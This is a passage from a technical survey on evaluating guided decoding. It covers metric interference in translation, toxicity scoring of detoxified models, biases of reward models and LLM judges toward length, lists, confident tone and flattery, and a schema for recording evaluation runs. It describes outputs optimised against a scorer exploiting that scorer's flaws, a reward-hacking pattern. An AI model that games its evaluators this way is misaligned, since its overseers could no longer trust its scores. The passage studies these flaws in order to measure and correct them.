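| Greedy | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| MBR with Prometheus | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Selecting translations with Prometheus raised their average Prometheus score by half a point on a five-point scale, a large gain for a judge of this kind, but COMET-22 scored the same translations below the greedy ones. Each of the two judges scored the other's choices slightly above the greedy translations. These scores may reflect a shared preference or real improvements that the translation metrics missed. Pombal and colleagues had no human ratings of these outputs, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

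Interference was milder when metrics were used indirectly, to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small Gemma model on 80,000 examples, selected from 10 million either at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the copy trained on its own selection, but most metrics scored all three copies trained on metric-selected examples above the one trained on random examples.

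### Where the distortion comes from

A higher average score can come from a small gain on every text or from a large distortion on some of them. To find out which, Pombal and colleagues compared the chrF and COMET-22 scores of individual translations. As a control, they improved the translations without using a metric, by replacing the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with its 70-billion-parameter version and decoding greedily with both. The two metrics agreed on whether a translation had got better or worse in over 70% of cases.

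Pombal and colleagues then kept the smaller model and replaced greedy decoding with COMET-guided MBR. The metrics still agreed on about 63% of translations, but on roughly a third, COMET-22 rose while chrF fell. Where chrF was unchanged, COMET-22 still rose by almost two points on average. Guiding with BLEURT also inflated COMET-22, though less. BLEURT and COMET-22 have a correlation of 0.75 on individual translations, and Pombal and colleagues conclude that evaluating with a correlated metric can be almost as misleading as reusing the metric that guided decoding.

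Comparing COMET-22 with human scores showed a similar distortion. The test compared GPT-4 and the larger Tower model, which used COMET-guided MBR, with the same four other systems. For a given difference in human scores, Tower's advantage in COMET-22 was larger than GPT-4's. GPT-4 and Tower differ in much more than decoding, so some of this gap could arise because COMET-22 generally scores Tower's translations higher, regardless of decoding.

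### Translation competitions

The data for this test came from WMT, an annual conference that runs translation competitions and pays for human evaluation. In 2024, the automatic metrics ranked the COMET-guided Tower system first in all eleven language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in all of them.

The organisers now warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use MBR or choose outputs by estimated quality. They say that the human ranking will replace it. WMT (2025) had planned to reduce metric bias by using a panel of LLM judges for the automatic ranking. A panel should reduce the effect of any one judge's errors, but the results for Prometheus suggest that it would still favour a system guided by a judge like those on the panel.

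Professional annotators marked error spans in the translations for the official ranking, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025). This costs far more than running a metric, but no competing system could have optimised for it directly.

Another response is to improve the guidance scorer. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidate translations in a round-robin vote, and reports a much higher correlation with human judgement than more standard quality-based selection achieves. If this result holds up, the system should select fewer errors. A high correlation still doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the winners to greedy translations, because the winners come from the top of the score range, where a scorer's errors matter most.

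### Correcting the guidance metric

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MINTADJUST, that needs no human ratings. It replaces the guidance metric's score for each translation with the score that other metrics would lead one to expect. In the main test, it worked as follows:

1. Take translations that no metric helped to choose. These were Tower's greedy translations.
2. Score each one with the guidance metric, COMET-22, and with four other metrics (chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX).
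3. Train a regression model to predict the COMET-22 score of a translation from its four other scores. Pombal and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many small decision trees.
4. Score the guided translations with the four other metrics, and use the regression model to predict their COMET-22 scores. Do the same for the competing systems.
5. Compare the systems by their average predicted score.

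Suppose a guided translation has a COMET-22 score of 90, but greedy translations with similar scores on the other metrics average 86. MINTADJUST lowers the guided translation's score to about 86, treating the other four points as interference. This is wrong if the higher score reflects a real improvement that the other metrics don't measure. MINTADJUST also doesn't correct errors that all the metrics share.

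To test MINTADJUST, Pombal and colleagues compared its rankings with the human rankings from WMT24, using soft pairwise accuracy. For two systems, let p_h be the p-value from a test of whether people prefer the first, and p_m the p-value from the same test with the metric's scores. The accuracy is the average, over all pairs of systems, of

1 − |p_h − p_m|

If the human ratings give a p-value of 0.02 and the metric gives 0.30, the pair scores 0.72. The score therefore depends on how closely the metric's statistical confidence matches that of the human ratings, as well as on whether the metric favours the same system as the human ratings. The table shows results for pairs that include the guided Tower system. The strong systems are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

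| Evaluation metric | Tower and any other system | Tower and a strong system |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET-22, unadjusted | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST's gain over unadjusted COMET-22 is 0.0001 across all systems and 0.0071 among the strong ones. Only about 32 pairs compare Tower with a strong system, so completely correcting the verdict on one pair would raise the average by more than 0.0071. MINTADJUST did do well more consistently, with an average rank across language pairs of 1.5 among the eight metrics and combinations in the strong-system comparison, compared with 2.2 for COMET-22.

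The accuracies are low where they matter most. A metric that gave every pair a p-value of 0.5 would score at least 0.5, so 0.68 is modest, and chrF's 0.46 is worse than an uninformative metric would score. xCOMET and MetricX matched the human rankings no better than COMET-22 did, even though COMET-22 had guided Tower's decoding, so the usual remedy of switching to one of them would not have helped.

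The choice of metrics made more difference than the correction. With only reference-based metrics as inputs, MINTADJUST reached 0.8512 across all systems, while simply averaging the rescaled scores of the same metrics reached 0.8457. The best version of MINTADJUST, which learned from the translations of all the other systems, reached 0.8656. Pombal and colleagues compared these versions on the same test data, so 0.8656 is probably somewhat too high.

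### Detoxified text

In translation, stronger guidance can make a metric overrate outputs. By contrast, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that toxicity scores overstated how toxic the text was once models were detoxified.

They started with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and tried three ways to make it less toxic, alone and in combination:

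- Removing documents from the training data if Perspective gave them a toxicity score above a threshold.
- Generating up to four responses and stopping at the first with a very low toxicity score from a separate classifier based on BERT, an older language model. If none scored low enough, the system returned the one with the lowest score.
- Steering each token with the plug-and-play method (PPLM) of Dathathri and colleagues.

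The second is close to best-of-4 with a held-out evaluation scorer, since Welbl and colleagues filtered with BERT and evaluated with Perspective. Their baseline was nucleus sampling, not greedy decoding.

By automatic scoring, the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 44% to 5% with the BERT filter, and to 1% with all three methods together. To check these scores, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. Since high toxicity scores are rare after detoxification, they included extra high-scoring texts, then weighted the ratings to compensate.

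The methods lowered both the average human toxicity rating and the average Perspective score, and the two measures ranked the methods in largely the same order. Agreement on individual texts was less consistent, as these Spearman correlations with the human ratings show.

| Method | BERT classifier | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| BERT filter | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| PPLM | 0.54 | 0.59 |
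| Strictest training filter | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Strictest training filter and BERT filter | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.49 |

With the BERT filter alone, the guidance scorer matched human ratings as well as before, but the held-out scorer matched them somewhat less well. This is the reverse of what one might expect. The likely explanation is that BERT and Perspective disagree about texts that pass the BERT filter but still get high Perspective scores. If BERT is usually right about these texts, most of the remaining high Perspective scores are mistakes.

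Perspective scores and human ratings disagreed mainly on texts with high scores. Among continuations of toxic prompts that scored above 0.75, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.65 for the original model to 0.13 after the strictest training filter. These figures are imprecise because the design called for only about 45 texts from the highest score band in each setting. In the setting with all three methods, Welbl and colleagues found only three such texts. But they also report that, after strong detoxification, people judged most texts with such scores to be harmless.

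Suppose, for example, that Perspective flags 100 of a model's texts, of which 80 are actually toxic. A filter then removes 72 of the toxic texts and 5 of the 20 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Really toxic | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Filter | 23 | 8 | 15 |
| Stronger filter | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The number of flagged texts falls by 77%, but the number of toxic ones falls by 90%, so the score understates the benefit. The stronger filter cuts the remaining flagged texts by more than half, but almost all of the additional texts it removes are harmless. Comparing the two filters by their scores would therefore greatly overstate the difference between them.

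Some of the harmless texts were about minorities. Among texts with scores above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the original model and 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. Lowering the score further would therefore mean avoiding the subject more often. Perspective also rated continuations of tweets in African-American English as toxic more often than continuations of tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity in both, though there were only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect.

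Human raters found the detoxified texts about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the originals. However, PPLM sometimes produces highly repetitive text, and Welbl and colleagues removed those outputs before the human evaluation, so PPLM's ratings exclude its worst failures. A fair test would show raters everything a user would see, or count the removed outputs as failures.

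Collecting this kind of evidence can also harm the raters. In a well-being survey, 62% of them said at least once that the task affected them worse than similar work without toxic text.

### Less toxic but less coherent

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare outputs directly for toxicity and coherence. Their method, AURA, weakens the neurons that respond most to toxic sentences. It isn't strictly guided decoding, because it doesn't use a score during decoding, but the same evaluation would suit guided decoding well.

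AURA treats each neuron as a toxicity classifier. It measures the neuron's AUROC, the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random toxic sentence than to a random harmless one. If the AUROC is above 0.5, AURA multiplies the neuron's output by

1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 has its output halved, and a perfect classifier is switched off.

Suau and colleagues scored toxicity automatically with a public classifier instead of Perspective, because Perspective could change or shut down. The classifier was trained on comment datasets released by Jigsaw, and the sentences used to identify the toxic neurons came from one of those datasets. The human ratings are therefore a valuable independent check on the automatic score.

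Suau and colleagues gave seven language models 100 prompts each, half of them toxic, and generated continuations with and without AURA. Five people compared each pair of continuations and could rate them equal. In the table, the automatic score is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The other columns show how often raters chose each version, and the remaining ratings were ties.

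| Model | Automatic score, original → AURA | Less toxic: AURA | Less toxic: original | More coherent: AURA | More coherent: original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 38% → 29% | 28% | 23% | 29% | 30% |
| MPT-7B | 33% → 19% | 36% | 12% | 15% | 34% |
| MPT-30B | 39% → 24% | 31% | 13% | 16% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% → 17% | 37% | 12% | 10% | 39% |
| Falcon-7B | 38% → 18% | 44% | 10% | 8% | 23% |
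| Falcon-40B | 40% → 24% | 34% | 15% | 14% | 28% |
| Llama-2-7B | 38% → 22% | 37% | 10% | 7% | 50% |
| Average | | 35% | 14% | 14% | 32% |

Raters confirmed that AURA's text was less toxic, and broadly confirmed which models it worked best on. Across the seven models, the proportional fall in the automatic toxicity score and the raters' net preference for AURA have a Spearman correlation of 0.79. This figure is rough with so few models, but GPT2-XL ranks last on both measures.

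The automatic quality checks agreed much less with the human raters. Suau and colleagues measured how well each modified model predicted Wikipedia text and answered common-sense questions. For Mistral-7B with AURA, perplexity on Wikipedia rose only from 6.2 to 7.0, and accuracy on the questions didn't change. Yet raters found the model's text less coherent with AURA in 39% of comparisons and more coherent in 10%. The automatic checks test whether the model can still handle text that somebody else has written, while the raters judged text the model wrote.

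Suau and colleagues' figures imply that AURA's text was less coherent in about 34% of the comparisons in which it was less toxic, compared with 32% overall. This small difference gives little support to their suggestion that coherence drops more often when AURA reduces toxicity. The loss of coherence therefore looks more like a general side effect of AURA than a consequence of each reduction in toxicity.

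### From translation to helpfulness

Khanov, Chakraborty, Kanai and their colleagues relied on automatic scorers in their comparisons of reward-guided chat. Pombal and colleagues want to study metric interference in tasks other than translation, but they say the necessary human ratings are scarce. Researchers therefore have to decide how much to infer about helpfulness from studies of translation.

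Choosing outputs by a score should also select some of the scorer's errors in chat, but the problem may be smaller or larger than in translation. Greedy decoding is a weaker baseline in chat, so a guided method has more room for real improvement, and the failure of single-metric MBR to beat greedy translations may be too pessimistic a guide. On the other hand, a chat response has no source text that limits what it can say. A reward model can score longer, more confident or more cheerful answers higher without the mismatch with the source that an added sentence would create in a translation.

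The human ratings are also less reliable than those for translation. Translation experts mark specific errors, which another expert can check. People comparing chat responses often disagree, as they did on MultiPref, and many may prefer confident answers, which the reward model also scores highly. Asking raters to identify wrong or missing information, as translation experts do, should reduce this problem, but it takes longer and requires people who know the subject.

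These translation studies also tested only methods that choose among complete outputs, so they don't show how much metrics overrate text from token-level guidance. PPLM and AURA are closer comparisons because both change the text as the model writes it. Their results suggest asking raters about coherence separately and including the outputs that went wrong.

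## Tests that change a response but not its quality

Human ratings can show that a scorer overrates guided text, but not which feature causes it. To find the cause, researchers edit responses so that one feature changes, such as length or tone, while the facts and advice stay the same. For example, "Yes, for up to three months" and "Yes, you can certainly freeze cooked rice, and it should keep for a period of up to three months" give the same advice about freezing cooked rice. A helpfulness scorer that consistently rates the second higher is rewarding length.

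Comparing ordinary long responses with ordinary short ones wouldn't show this, because the long ones may also contain more useful information.

### Making the edits

A language model usually does the editing, and it tends to change more than it was asked to. For example, in *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rewrite a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. When it rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. The two rewrites both have good spelling, so comparing them correctly shows no effect.

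RATE therefore compares rewrites only with other rewrites. For a short response, it measures the effect of length as follows:

1. Have the language model lengthen the response and change nothing else.
2. Have it shorten the result again.
3. Subtract the score of the shortened version from the score of the lengthened one.

For a long response, the first two steps happen in the opposite order. The average difference is accurate if the unintended changes are the same in both directions and add a fixed amount to the score. Length is hard to test because a model that has to add words may add facts too. Still, Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found a much smaller effect of length with RATE than in a comparison of unedited responses.

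An edit can also improve a response, so people need to compare the versions too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to edit responses to 100 requests for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Four reward models, three LLM judges and three people per pair then chose between the two versions.

The study reports skew, the share of pairs in which a scorer picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which its pick differs from that of the majority of human raters. Miscalibration averaged 39.4%. Skew matters more when comparing decoding methods, because miscalibration includes random errors that favour neither version. If a scorer and the human majority each picked the longer version in 60% of pairs, but independently of each other, miscalibration would be 48% even though the scorer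 favoured length no more than the humans did.

### Length

Overall, the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, but some newer reward models are biased toward shorter responses.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words), then with a wordier version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer more often when it was wordier. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the wordier version less often than the shorter one. A guided decoding method that produces longer responses could therefore score higher or lower because of the reward model's bias.

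### Lists and headings

Reward models preferred responses with lists 89.5% of the time in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which looks like the strongest of the five biases. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because people mostly preferred the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs.

A reward model's preference for formatting becomes a problem when it outweighs the content. In some RM-Bench comparisons the better response has the more elaborate style, and in others it has the plainer style. Shinoda and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter reward model was right on 92.8% of the first type and 52.4% of the second, where guessing would give 50%.

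*BiasReducer* (2026) uses unedited pairs of responses from a public chat comparison site. In each pair, people preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These examples are realistic, but a scorer that always chose the shorter response would get a perfect score. Researchers should also test pairs in which people preferred the longer response.

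### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models respond to tone by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers. When only the correct answer began this way, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers, although the hedged ones are less misleading.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which LLM judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. This could distort a test of guided decoding meant to improve honesty, because the judge would give lower scores to a method that made the model express more uncertainty.

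Flattery is a related problem. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges preferred the more flattering version of a response about 75 to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. The reward models' rate was close to the human rate.

### Order of presentation

To test whether an LLM judge favours the first or second response regardless of content, researchers swap their order and count how often its choice changes. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses 500 chat comparisons for this test.

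Randomising the order prevents this bias from favouring one method, but the bias still makes any real difference look smaller. If a judge would prefer the guided response on 60% of prompts, but picks whichever response comes first on a random fifth of them, the expected win rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 58%. Judging every pair in both orders, and counting a changed choice as a tie, shows how often the order determines the choice.

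A reward model scores each response separately, so the order in which responses are presented can't bias it. But the order of material within a response can still affect the score. Fein and colleagues changed the position of the correct answer among the options in a text and found differences of 2 to 28%, depending on the reward model and position.

### Empty and constant answers

A scorer should also give low helpfulness scores to responses that ignore the request. Researchers can test this by replacing every greedy response with an empty one, or with a fixed reply such as "Great question! I hope this helps." If the fixed reply often beats real answers, the scorer is unsuitable for measuring helpfulness. The test is easy and worth running because fixed replies have earned top scores on automatic benchmarks in the past.

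Simple formulas need checking too. The diversity formula in ARGS divides zero by zero for an empty response. If the software skips empty responses, the metric doesn't penalize a decoder for producing them.

A complementary test hides the request and keeps the responses. Gui and colleagues did this with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. One Skywork reward model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with 81.2% accuracy when given the question and 79.2% when the question was masked. Such a small drop isn't alarming for mathematics, where a solution often reveals the problem and can contain visible mistakes. It would be more worrying on open-ended requests, because the scorer would have little basis for scoring relevance without the request.

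### Length-controlled win rates

Instead of editing responses, researchers can adjust for length statistically. The best-known example is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts. For a comparison of guided and greedy responses, this would be

P(judge prefers guided) = σ( a + b × tanh(d / s) + c )

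Here, d is the guided response's length minus the greedy one's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences across prompts. The tanh function keeps the length term between −b and b, which limits the effect of a few very long responses. The term c accounts for differences between prompts, and a is the guided method's advantage apart from length. After fitting the regression, researchers set d to 0 and average the predicted probabilities over the prompts.

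With a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a guided response longer by s has a predicted 62% chance of winning. At equal length, the chance falls to 52.5%, so most of the apparent advantage comes from length.

The adjustment has several weaknesses:

- It can remove real improvements. If guided responses are longer because they include a necessary warning, the regression may attribute the benefit to length.
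- If nearly all the guided responses are much longer than the greedy ones, the result at equal length is an extrapolation from few or no examples.
- It leaves the judge's other preferences in place, such as those for lists or a confident tone.

The length-controlled and ordinary win rates can also change in opposite directions. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on responses ranked by the reward model GRM. Adding a length penalty to GRM raised the trained model's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered its ordinary win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%.

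### Removing the bias from a reward model

Shinoda and colleagues also propose a way to reduce several biases at once without retraining the reward model. Their method, CIRM, is based on the idea that certain neurons respond mainly to surface features:

1. Run the reward model on a validation set of 500 examples and record each neuron's activation after the last token.
2. Calculate how closely each activation correlates with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the request.
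3. For each feature, select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations.
4. When scoring new responses, replace those neurons' activations with their median values from the validation set.

CIRM changes fewer than 2% of the neurons. The table compares it with two methods that correct only for length: a fixed penalty per character and a local regression that estimates how reward varies with length. The first two columns show accuracy percentages on RewardBench, and the last two show them on RM-Bench.

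| Reward model | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | Better response is more stylish | Better response is plainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.9 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 45.7 |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.1 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 51.3 |
| GRM, local regression | 90.6 | 88.4 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| GRM, CIRM | 90.2 | 89.4 | 86.2 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
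| FsfairX, local regression | 93.5 | 86.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 95.3 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 49.0 |

CIRM does little harm, but it removes little of the bias. It hardly changes FsfairX's accuracy when the better response is shorter, and slightly lowers it when the better response is plainer. Local regression has a much larger effect, but it reverses FsfairX's preference on RM-Bench instead of removing it.

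The results from training language models on the corrected rankings are more favourable. With CIRM applied to GRM, Llama-3-8B's ordinary win rate rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, and its length-controlled rate from 37.5% to 41.9%. With FsfairX, both rates rose by less than two points. But FsfairX scored the longer response higher in 63.4% of the training pairs with CIRM and 63.2% without it, so a weaker bias towards length can't explain those gains. LLM judges, which may have similar biases, scored all these comparisons.

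Fein and colleagues remove a bias by finding a direction for it in the reward model's internal activations and subtracting the part of each activation that lies along that direction. For length, the direction is the average activation for wordy answers minus the average for concise ones. In best-of-64 sampling on mathematics problems, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right.

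Removing one bias can strengthen the effect of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that penalised length. Its responses became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature. They recommend applying the corrected reward model to at least two language models, through best-of-N sampling or training, then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness in the new outputs. Researchers who guide decoding with a corrected reward model should do the same.

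### A check on guided decoding

A scorer's sensitivity to a feature affects the comparison with greedy decoding only if the guidance changes that feature. A judge may love lists, but this doesn't help the guided method if both methods write equally many. The check therefore starts with the outputs:

1. Find the features that guided outputs gain over greedy ones. A program can count words, list items, headings, bold text, exclamation marks and hedging phrases in both sets.
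2. Edit the greedy outputs to add the same amount of each feature. If guided responses are 60 words longer on average, the edited ones should be too.
3. Score the edited outputs with the evaluation scorer, and calculate how much of the guided method's gain they reproduce.

In this invented example, a judge compares each version with the same fixed set of reference responses. The guided outputs are longer than the greedy ones but otherwise similar in style.

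| Version | Win rate against the references |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 40% |
| Guided | 52% |
| Greedy, lengthened | 48% |
| Greedy, lengthened and then shortened again | 41% |

The judge-measured gain of guided decoding over greedy decoding is 12 points. Lengthening the greedy outputs raises their win rate by 8 points, to 48%. Shortening them also raises it, by 1 point to 41%, so 1 of the 8 points comes from the rewriting itself. Length alone therefore reproduces 7 of the 12 points.

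If the extra words make the responses more useful, the 7-point difference in win rate isn't all scorer bias. Human raters can compare the lengthened and shortened versions with the same references. If the raters' win rate for the lengthened version is 3 points higher than for the shortened one, about 4 of the 7 points are bias.

The estimate also requires many prompts. If lengthening changes the judge's verdict on 100 of 500 prompts, the 7-point effect has a margin of error of about 4 points.

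Editing the guided outputs as well gives a useful second estimate of how length affects win rate. If length matters equally in both sets, shortening the guided outputs to the length of the greedy ones should lower their win rate by about 7 points. Reber and colleagues warn that adding a feature and removing it can have effects of different sizes.

When guidance changes several features, researchers should also test them together. If changing length alone reproduces 7 points of the score difference and adding lists alone reproduces 4, making both changes may reproduce fewer than 11, because turning a paragraph into a list often makes it longer.

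The other 5 points in the example could be a real improvement or a response to some feature that nobody tested. Training a small classifier to tell guided from greedy text could suggest more features to test, and *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for unlisted biases in LLM judges. But some features are hard to edit separately. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlate weakly with how much a text resembles the writing of particular language models, which involves word choice, phrasing and content at once.

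## Recording the comparison in structured form

Most of the checks described so far need the individual responses and scores, which papers often leave out. Without them, for example, readers can't separate ARGS's wins over greedy decoding from its ties. A good record lets another researcher recompute every published figure.

Records of evaluation results also often omit the settings used. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 200,000 evaluation results from 31 source formats. Averaged over the formats, only 23% of the results included a temperature and 23% a token limit. The language model LLaMA 65B had published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the two results came from different evaluation software.

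### Three linked tables

A run is one pass through the prompts with one model and one decoding set-up. Each run produces many responses, and each response can have many scores, so the record needs three tables, one each for runs, responses and scores.

| Table | Fields |
|---|---|
| Runs | Run ID, model and revision, system prompt, decoding method, w, k, N, guidance scorer and version, seed, token limit, software, hardware, number format, batch size, computation |
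| Responses | Response ID, run ID, prompt ID and hash, full text, length in tokens, stop reason, whether the method returned this response or discarded it |
| Scores | Response ID (or two IDs in the order shown), quality measured, scorer and version, date, prompt template, raw output, parsed value, status, link to the guidance scorer |

In the runs table, w, k and N show how strong the guidance was. The seed has no effect on greedy decoding, but reproducing the candidates from best-of-N and MBR requires it. The easiest way to compare computation is to count the passes through each model, since running time also depends on the hardware.

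The name of the guidance scorer may not be enough to repeat a run. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) steered a Llama 3 model towards a "goal state". This is the average of a reward model's internal representations of some highly rated responses from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the same reward model and either the goal state or the list of responses used to compute it.

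Keeping the full text in the responses table lets researchers apply a better scorer later. It also reveals failures that a score doesn't show. When Batzner and colleagues reran some public evaluations, they found that the Pythia models' official outputs on one reasoning benchmark were empty. These had scored zero, so from the scores alone they would look like wrong answers. The new outputs contained text and scored low, but above zero.

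On another benchmark, the official run and the rerun used different examples, although both followed the same recipe. Comparing hashes of the prompts would reveal this, because a hash is a short code calculated from the text and almost certainly changes if the text does.

The stop reason shows whether the model ended the response itself or reached the token limit. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) includes an answer about JavaScript in which the model repeats one passage until it reaches the limit. Filtering by stop reason would find most responses like this without anyone reading every response.

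For best-of-N, the discarded candidates and their guidance scores are worth keeping. They show how much the score varies across ordinary responses, and this variation is the unit for comparing gains on different scales. With 500 prompts and N = 16, the 8,000 responses take up roughly 5 megabytes at about 100 words each.

### What a score needs beside it

The scores table has one row for each unaveraged score, because win rates can't be calculated from averages, and an average doesn't show whether a gain came from many prompts or a few. Nath and colleagues report separate gains for helpfulness (9.6%), correctness (12.2%), coherence (16.5%) and complexity (21.6%), so each of their responses would need at least four rows. Human ratings can go in the same table, with an anonymous rater ID in place of the scorer's name.

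The scorer's version has to include the exact formula. Batzner and colleagues calculated the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on one text collection as 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, from the same total loss. A paper that reported only "perplexity" could make one model look much better than another just by averaging one model's loss over tokens and the other's over words. The date matters for online scorers that can change without notice, as Perspective API did.

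The status field distinguishes ties from failures. A tie is a verdict, so its status is "ok" and its value is "tie". If the software can't find a verdict in the judge's output, the value is empty and the status is "parse_failed". Network errors and refusals by the judge need their own status labels.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs. The guided response wins 45, loses 35 and ties 12, and the software can't read the other 8 verdicts. If each tie counts as half a win, the guided method's win rate is 55.4% of the readable verdicts. The rate would be 51% if the unreadable verdicts counted as losses and 59% if they counted as wins. A reader needs the status field to tell which of these rates a paper has reported.

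The last field records any link between the evaluation scorer and the guidance scorer, such as a shared base model, preference data, labelling model or developer. "None found" should be a different value from "not checked". The researchers who ran the study are best placed to fill this in, because a later reader may not know where a scorer's training data came from.

### One prompt under greedy and guided decoding

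This invented record covers one prompt: "Does cooked rice freeze well? Answer in under 20 words." It leaves out some fields to save space.

```json
{
  "runs": [
    {"run_id": "R1", "model": "example-8b@rev3", "method": "greedy",
     "w": 0, "k": 1, "N": 1, "guidance_scorer": null,
     "max_tokens": 128, "number_format": "fp32",
     "batch_size": 1, "passes_per_token": 1},
    {"run_id": "R2", "model": "example-8b@rev3", "method": "token_guided",
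     "w": 1.5, "k": 10, "N": 1, "guidance_scorer": "reward-A@v2",
     "max_tokens": 128, "number_format": "fp32",
     "batch_size": 1, "passes_per_token": 11}
  ],
  "responses": [
    {"response_id": "R1-17", "run_id": "R1", "prompt_id": 17,
     "text": "Yes, cooked rice freezes well.",
     "tokens": 7, "stop_reason": "end_marker"},
    {"response_id": "R2-17", "run_id": "R2", "prompt_id": 17,
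     "text": "Great question! Yes, cooked rice freezes well. Cool it quickly, freeze it in portions and reheat it until steaming hot.",
     "tokens": 25, "stop_reason": "end_marker"}
  ],
  "scores": [
    {"shown": ["R1-17"], "quality": "helpfulness", "scorer": "judge-B@v5",
     "raw": "Correct but brief. Score: 6", "value": 6,
     "status": "ok", "link": null},
    {"shown": ["R1-17"], "quality": "safety", "scorer": "guard-C@v1",
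     "raw": "unsafe: 0.02", "value": 0.02, "status": "ok", "link": null},
    {"shown": ["R1-17"], "quality": "style", "scorer": "under-20-words@v1",
     "raw": "5", "value": 1, "status": "ok", "link": null},
    {"shown": ["R2-17"], "quality": "helpfulness", "scorer": "judge-B@v5",
     "raw": "Correct, with useful advice. Score: 8", "value": 8,
     "status": "ok", "link": "preference_data"},
    {"shown": ["R2-17"], "quality": "safety", "scorer": "guard-C@v1",
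     "raw": "unsafe: 0.01", "value": 0.01,
     "status": "ok", "link": "none_found"},
    {"shown": ["R2-17"], "quality": "style", "scorer": "under-20-words@v1",
     "raw": "20", "value": 0, "status": "ok", "link": "none_found"}
  ]
}
```

The guided response scores two points higher on helpfulness but breaks the word limit by one word. The raw count of 20 shows how small the miss was. The link field shows that the helpfulness judge was trained on some of the same preference data as the guidance scorer, so the two-point gain needs more checking than the style result. The greedy rows have no link because greedy decoding has no guidance scorer.

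If the judge compares two responses directly, "shown" lists both IDs in the order the judge saw them. Judging the pair again in the opposite order adds a second row.

### Getting a valid verdict from a judge

A judge that answers in ordinary prose may write "Both are good, though I lean towards the second", which is hard for a program to classify as a win or a tie. A function call avoids this problem because the researcher describes a function and its arguments, and the judge returns values for those arguments. Some software also enforces the format as the judge writes by blocking any token that would break it.

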